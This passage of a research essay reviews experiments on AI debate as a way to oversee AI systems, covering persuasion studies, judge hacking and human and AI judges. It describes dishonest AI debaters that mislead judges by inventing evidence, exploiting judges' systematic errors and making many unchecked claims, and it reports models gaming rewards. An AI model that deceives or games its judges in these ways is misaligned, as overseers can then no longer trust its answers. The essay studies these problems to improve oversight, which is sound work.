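His hope that debate will fail only after it has helped researchers find a better method greatly reduces what debate has to achieve, but it requires AI systems to become able to help solve alignment before their search for persuasive arguments defeats human judges. These two points could be close together, because a system that can find new ideas in a difficult field may also be good at finding arguments that people will accept.

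Another commenter, Ofer, considered whether researchers could avoid the second level by training systems to roughly human level and then running many copies. He warned that this may be harder than it sounds because, unlike maximising a rating, it requires hitting a narrow target. He quoted Yudkowsky's remark that it is harder to build a Go program that plays exactly like the master Shuusaku than one that beats him.

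### When both sides search

In debate, unlike in Yudkowsky's sentence-rating system, a second system is also searching, and it gains by exposing flaws in the first system's arguments. Ngo expects strong debaters to catch the small errors that go unpunished in debates between people, and the judge could then treat each one as a lie and decide the debate on it. An honest debater might sometimes lose because of a careless slip, but Ngo points out that researchers can reduce the role of luck by running an AI debate many times. Repetition would not help with a weakness that affects the judge every time.

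In the signal detection model, a judge can become more accurate when both sides search for persuasive arguments. The illustrative judge, with a d′ of 1.03, picks the right side 77% of the time when each side presents one argument chosen at random. If each side instead searches through a thousand arguments and presents the one that will impress the judge most, the judge is right about 98% of the time. The best of a thousand arguments varies much less in persuasiveness from debate to debate than a random one does, so luck less often outweighs the true side's advantage. A similar effect might explain why judges did better with debaters optimised for persuasiveness in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

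The result is very different if the false side has more freedom. Suppose arguments for the false answer are no more convincing on average than before, but vary 50% more in how convincing they seem, because a liar, unlike an honest debater, can invent evidence. With one random argument on each side, the judge is still right 72% of the time. When each side presents the most convincing of a thousand arguments, the judge is right only about 16% of the time.

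These figures don't account for replies. In a real debate, the honest side could respond to invented evidence, and the most impressive lies might be the easiest to refute. Irving and colleagues' central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, implies that replies will usually remove the liar's advantage.

However, an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and still lose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) analyzes 24 debates in which the strongest AI judge chose the wrong side. Half came from ProntoQA, a test of logical reasoning, and in 11 of these 12 the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not use this.

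The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often invite popular misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two more, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. The researchers looked only at debates that the judge got wrong, so these numbers do not measure how often such mistakes happen, and a human judge might make different ones. But these debates are good evidence that an opponent's objections are not enough to protect a judge.

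An opponent also protects the judge less if one debater is stronger than the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* predicts that stronger debaters will win even from positions that favour the weaker side, and that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, as people sometimes do in Go. Complications make the result less predictable, which can only help someone who expects to lose.

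### Experiments on persuasion by AI

Experiments on how well current AI systems persuade people give some idea of what a judge would face. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had 888 people answer ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to talk them into an answer. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful and earned money for correct answers, while the human persuaders earned money for persuading them.

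The table gives the quiz takers' accuracy, with the average of the two kinds of persuasion in the last column.

| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | n/a | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude was better than people at persuading quiz takers toward both right and wrong answers, and the quiz takers ended up no more accurate on average than if nobody had talked to them. To measure how well they told right answers from wrong ones, we can count them as accepting an argument whenever they chose the answer it supported. People working alone would have agreed with a persuader 70.2% of the time when the persuader's answer was right and 29.8% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 1.06. The d′ was also about 1.06 with Claude and about 1.09 with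 human persuaders. So the persuaders made people more willing to accept whatever they argued for, but no better at telling whether it was true. These figures come from group averages, so they may hide differences between people.

In a follow-up with another AI model, DeepSeek v3, people did slightly worse than this. Their accuracy was 75.3% alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. By the same calculation, d′ fell from about 1.37 to 1.18.

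People did become more resistant to the AI persuaders during the quiz. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than with a human persuader and fell by about one point per question, mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, their later compliance dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model's arguments after noticing it was unreliable.

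This kind of learning is less useful when the debaters are copies of one system, because distrusting the system doesn't favour either side in the next debate. It could still help within a single debate, if the judge doubts a debater's other claims after one is proven to be a lie.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that where training and prompting made language models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. The study tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasive effect by up to 51%, and prompts that told them how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Nobody had rewarded the models for lying, and training by debate could produce the same pattern unless opponents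 regularly exposed false claims.

In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied their earlier conversations, the gap was still 4.1 points.

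The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before replying. Without these limits, the systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. The limits reduced the systems' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

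People hardly noticed which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with how much people thought their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. These results are a serious problem for the hope that people can screen a persuasive AI system's claims without help.

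Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be reassuring about political campaigns, but AI debate trains debaters on the judge's immediate verdict.

Not all research finds that AI systems persuade better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found an average difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations between the two, which could easily be due to chance. The results depended on the model, the subject and whether people had a conversation or only read a message, although there were few studies. The AI systems' advantage in the 2026 experiments likewise depended on letting them write long, fast replies.

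These results apply only partly to AI debate because most of the experiments had no opposing debater. In Liu and colleagues' quiz and in the conversations with elite debaters, one persuader talked to one person. This is close to consultancy, the comparison condition in which a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer. The political experiments were also about opinions, so they can't show whether persuasion led people towards the right answer.

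An equally capable opponent could point out false claims that people miss on their own. But each rebuttal takes up part of the opponent's turn, and replying to 37 claims in a conversation would take up most of it. The 2026 experiment suggests that limits on length remove much of the advantage AI systems get from making many claims, though they would not stop a debater from searching for the most persuasive 50 words.

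### Judge hacking

Researchers now call this problem judge hacking, meaning that a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's errors and biases. Carro and colleagues describe a theoretical paper about it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. In a recursive protocol, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the judge can decide it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic errors, and they call urgently for solutions.

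A judge's average accuracy can hide this danger. Suppose a judge decides 99% of simple claims correctly, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any of 1,000 such claims. The judge is wrong about roughly ten of them. If the errors were random and different each time, steering would not help the debater. But if the judge always gets the same ten claims wrong, and in the debater's favour, the debater can learn to end every debate on one of them. Voudouris and his co-authors therefore argue that a judge's accuracy matters most on the claims it judges worst, among those a debater can reach. Ordinary experiments do not measure this because they average over many questions.

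They suggest that a diverse jury might help. As with the students who voted without chatting, a majority is more accurate than its members when most of them are right and they make different mistakes. If all the jurors share a misconception, adding more people like them will not help.

Carro and colleagues tested the suggestion on AI judges prompted to start with true or false beliefs about a topic. Increasing a panel from three copies of one model to seven did not significantly improve its verdicts. When seven copies discussed the debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. When seven judges from a mixture of models with different personas discussed it, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

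In panels of seven copies of the same judge, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with a wrong answer switched to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. This fits the argument for diversity, though the mixed panels differed in both models and personas, so we cannot tell which helped. The debaters also argued for fixed statements and were not trained against these juries. It is unclear whether a debater trained against a diverse jury would find an error that its members share.

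Carro and colleagues report that in a project by Wells and co-authors, training models by debate with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence. In RLAIF, an AI system rather than a person rates the model's answers. Adding debate led to less reward hacking than standard RLAIF, meaning that models less often got a high reward without doing the task properly.

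To guard against debaters' tricks, the researchers in that work instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language. The judge also had to mark a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the debater might have cited a result that doesn't exist. This rule is sensible in mathematics, where a debater can write out a proof. A judge who applied it to medicine or public policy would also have to reject most honest arguments, since they depend on evidence that nobody can reproduce in a debate.

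## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

People judged debates in Irving and colleagues' informal game and in the trials that Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020. Since 2022, researchers have published experiments that measure how often human judges reach the right answer. In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time. To find out whether a debate helped, the researchers compare the judge's verdicts with the answers of unaided people, the judge's own answers before the debate, or verdicts after consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. The consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would also be right about half the time.

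The experiments also differ in what the judge could check. In some, the debaters quoted a text and the judge knew that the quotations were genuine. In others, the judge could rely only on the debaters' claims and some general knowledge.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues published two experiments with questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. One experiment used single-turn debates and the other used two-turn debates. Carro and colleagues report that these short debates, held without full access to the information, did not make judges more accurate.

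*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the first experiment in which debate clearly helped, run at New York University. The main debaters were people standing in for future AI systems. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. The researchers chose questions that readers answered correctly with unlimited time but mostly got wrong in 45 seconds.

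The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. These quotations were like the pixels in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, since a dishonest debater could choose misleading ones but could not alter them. The quotations also made the right answer partly demonstrable.

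After each round, the judge stated how probable each answer was and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. Saying 90% scores about −0.15 if the judge is right and −3.3 if the judge is wrong, so overconfidence is expensive.

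Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a just significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% immediately.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time. Most of the judges had competed in debating, which makes them unusual.

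Judges may have done better in debates than in consultancies simply because they heard a case for each answer, and not because the debaters exposed each other's errors. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed honest ones about 88% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. The signal detection formula for choosing between two arguments then predicts that the same judges would be right 84% of the time if they heard both sides, which matches the accuracy in the debates.

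This calculation is rough and ignores that each debater had only half as much space as a consultant. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports an experiment with AI judges in which removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism of the proposed answer produced most of the benefit.

The researchers at New York University also looked for the causes of the roughly 24 wrong verdicts in the debates. In 46% of these cases, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument that the judge missed, and in 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a mistaken intuition the judge held. Judges had also ended 25% of these debates after one round, before either side could reply. A rule requiring a second round would prevent these early endings, but the judges who missed clear arguments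 failed to evaluate them properly.

Judges differed in skill. The best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. This offers some support for Irving and Askell's hope of finding superjudges, although picking out the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates the differences in skill.

When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving people at the time, and in consultancies judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also quoted much less of the story than human debaters did and often repeated the same passages.

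### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a similar experiment with better AI debaters. Software again confirmed which quotations came from the story. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one the judge would probably find most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

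Unaided people chose the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 78% for judges after consultancy and 88% after debate. In earlier research, people who had read the stories answered 89% of similar questions correctly, although the researchers expected such readers to do better on the questions used here. The signal detection formula again comes close to explaining the difference between debate and consultancy. If judges were equally good with honest and dishonest consultants, 78% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and the formula predicts 86% after hearing both sides.

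The paper also reports that making debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate, though the detailed evidence comes from AI judges. The researchers created 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, mainly by changing how many drafts each could choose from, and had them compete. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters.

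By contrast, having more drafts to choose from helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones and made the judge less accurate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points in a similar direction for people. When there was no opponent, arguing for the truth helped AI persuaders less than it helped human ones.

These results give some support to premise 5, that judges can cope with debaters trained to persuade, but only over a limited range. Choosing the best of 16 drafts optimizes much less strongly than training on thousands of verdicts. The dishonest debaters also could not invent quotations, so they lacked the extra freedom that makes stronger optimization dangerous in the signal detection model.

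### What the hidden story contributes

Hiding the story from the judge helps debate because the judge starts with almost no idea of the answer and can learn a lot from the genuine passages the debaters supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate has a smaller advantage when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that part of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge, and only part from helping the judge evaluate it.

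*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared the two situations, using AI models as judges. When only the debaters could read the text, debate produced better answers than the judge gave alone. In mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in these tasks could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate still did better than consultancy, but consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than the judge alone, because a consultant with a wrong answer misleads the judge.

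### Claims on which judges already have opinions

The judges at New York University started out undecided, giving each answer a probability of between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people with opinions to defend. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. These judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels based on scientific articles.

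One copy of GPT-4o argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, citing scientific sources the researchers had given them. The judge could question either copy after each round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one side. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each about 11 minutes long. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

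| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. These are the differences, in percentage points, between final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised both groups' scores by about 7 points from their first answers. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. The 4.7-point difference for sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

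We calculate that before talking to a lone consultant, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who were right and 39% of those who were wrong. Afterwards they agreed with 84% and 63%. Their d′ rose only from about 0.58 to 0.67, so they believed more of what they heard but became barely better at telling whether it was true. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers responded to AI persuaders in much the same way. When a consultant with the wrong answer challenged a judge who had been right, the judge gave in about half the time.

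Mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debates. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies (lower is better). Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

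A judge's confidence in a particular answer is a better test of prior belief than whether the judge is mainstream or sceptical, because those two groups were right about equally often at the start. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 62% of debates if their confidence was below 40 out of 100, but in only 33% if it was above 70. This agrees with research on political arguments, in which people rate arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. But only 13% of confident judges who began with the right answer switched to the wrong one, so debate moved confident people towards the truth more often than away from it.

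The effective sample is smaller than 448 sessions, because each judge took part in several. A judge who learned something about Covid-19 or GPT-4o's habits in one session could use it in the next.

### Unfamiliar topics with nothing to check

Carro and colleagues removed both the hidden text and the strong opinions. They report results from 507 people recruited online, although the groups in their detailed results add up to 493. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as quantum computers, controlled nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models.

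For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that in 2022 the Frontier supercomputer became the first public exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations per second. The false one was that it was the first petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. The copies had no source to quote, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up.

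A judge could therefore check the arguments only for consistency with one another and with general knowledge. One debate was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". A judge who remembered Concorde could settle this immediately, but otherwise had to choose between two confident assertions.

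The rules may have helped honest debaters in such cases. The researchers required each side to argue consistently from a general claim, to stop the two from drifting towards the same position. The dishonest debater in this example had to maintain that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft, which is easier to recognise as false than a claim about a detail of American policy.

Before reading anything, participants said which general claim they believed, then which specific statement they believed. The researchers balanced the groups, removing some people at random where necessary, so that about half of the judges started with a false general belief. The judges' starting accuracy therefore depends partly on the design and does not measure how much the public knows.

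Of the 92 people who read one debate and judged it alone, 41.3% chose the true statement before reading it and 57.6% did afterwards. Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

### How certain the gain is

The percentages for debate correspond to 38 and then 53 of the 92 judges. The standard error of 57.6% is √(0.576 × 0.424 / 92), or about 5.2 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. The interval includes 50%, so this group's final score does not show that people who have read such a debate do better than guessing.

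The evidence that accuracy rose is stronger. After the debate, 19 people switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. The researchers' test, which corrects for multiple comparisons, gives p = 0.028.

The judges were responding to something in the arguments that favoured the truth, since 35% of those who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. A debate that confused everybody into guessing would also have raised accuracy, by about 9 points, because the judges started below 50%, but confusion should unsettle those who were right and those who were wrong equally.

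Two other groups went through the same steps before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among 127 people who would later talk to one another, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among 105 people who would later talk to AI models. The 16-point gain is the largest of three results from almost identical procedures.

Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The 95% intervals are about 53% to 64% for the final accuracy, which excludes chance, and about 5 to 16 points for the gain. The combined result is better evidence that debate helped than the result for the 92 judges alone, but it suggests a smaller benefit.

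Whether debate did better than consultancy is less certain. The gain in the combined groups was about 13 points larger than the change in the consultancy group, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 to 28 points. The consultancy group had only 80 people, too few to show whether the difference is real. These intervals are calculated directly from the published counts and treat every judge as independent, even though some read the same debate.

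### Whether mistaken beliefs hold judges back

In the group of 92, people with a false general belief improved more, from 20.0% to 44.4%, than people with a true one, who improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. This is mostly because more people with a false general belief started with the wrong statement. The rate of switching from the wrong statement to the right one was almost the same, at 13 of 36 people (36%) with a false general belief and 6 of 18 (33%) with a true one.

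A false general belief about the subject therefore did not seem to stop people from accepting a correct argument. But these beliefs were weak, people had little reason to defend them, and the numbers are small. In all three groups, people who began with a false general belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one after the debate.

The researchers also tested whether a debate changes what people believe about related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different pair of statements on the same topic. For example, after the debate about supersonic flights in the United States, they might judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate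 carries over to related questions, but their evidence is weak because 58.4% is not significantly better than chance.

As in the other experiments, people who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Verdicts given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were 75% accurate, compared with 61% for all verdicts, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. Researchers training an AI system by debate could use only the confident verdicts, provided the debaters did not learn to make judges confident in wrong answers.

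None of the questions required a long chain of reasoning, so the experiment does not test obfuscated arguments. The debaters received only written instructions to win and were not trained against human judges. The researchers wrote the statements, and no experts in these subjects checked them.

### Judges who discuss and judges who vote

If people evaluate one another's arguments well, judges might correct one another by discussing a debate afterwards. Carro and colleagues tested this by putting the 127 judges in chat rooms of two to four people for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Six judges switched to the true statement and seven switched away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

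Discussion had a very different effect on Wason's card puzzle, where groups often found an answer few of their members had found alone. If every chat room with at least one correct member had settled on the right answer, accuracy in groups of three would have risen from 63% to about 95%. Most groups of three would contain both views if each member had a 63% chance of being right, so there must have been enough disagreement for discussion to help. But members who had chosen the true statement had no proof to show the others. Everyone in a room had also read the same short debate, so discussion added few new facts.

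Discussion with AI models did little more to improve accuracy. The 105 judges in the other group each talked to two models, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Voting seemed to work better. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had already judged the same debate alone, and counted the majority's choice as the group's verdict. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

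The members of these groups never met, so the improvement cannot have come from people evaluating one another's arguments. If three independent voters are each right 58.6% of the time, the average for the combined groups, their majority is right 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the voting groups achieved. Voting cancelled some individual errors but preserved shared ones. Groups in which most members began with a false general belief were right only 41.7% of the time after the debate, compared with 83.3% for the others.

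### AI judges

AI judges share the human pattern only in part. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared how well language models judge answers with how well they produce them, on tasks such as rejecting a false assumption in a question or completing a deduction. Many models were better at judging, which resembles premise 2, but the tasks involved no debates. When Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges, only one of five leading models, GPT-5.2, became significantly more accurate after debates, rising from 85% to 90%. They also instructed models to hold false beliefs about a topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, from 4% to 20%. Smaller models depended heavily on the order of the arguments, and one version of Llama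 was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI judges assessed answers to coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from them. Debate did better than consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony without checking it.

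### The results side by side

The percentages below are the shares of verdicts that were right. Judges are human unless the table gives them as AI models.

| Study | What the judge could check | Baseline | Result of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Incomplete access to the text | Judges without a debate | No gain |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | Genuine quotations from a hidden story | Consultancy 74% | 84% |
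| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, GPT-4 as debater | Genuine quotations from a hidden story | Consultancy 80% | 78%, no significant difference |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Genuine quotations from a hidden story | Unaided 60%, consultancy 78% | 88% |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, AI judges | Quotations in some tasks, the full problem in others | The judge answering alone | Better with a hidden text, mixed without |
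| Rahman and colleagues | Citations and general knowledge | First answer 63.2%, consultancy 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues, 92 single judges | General knowledge only | First answer 41.3%, consultancy 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, three groups combined | General knowledge only | First answer 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, judges who then discussed | General knowledge and one another's views | After the debate 63.0% | 62.2% after discussion |
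| Carro and colleagues, votes by groups of three | General knowledge only | Vote before the debate 43.1% | 62.5% |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, AI judges | The full problem and the proposed answer | Consultancy | Better in three of five pairings |
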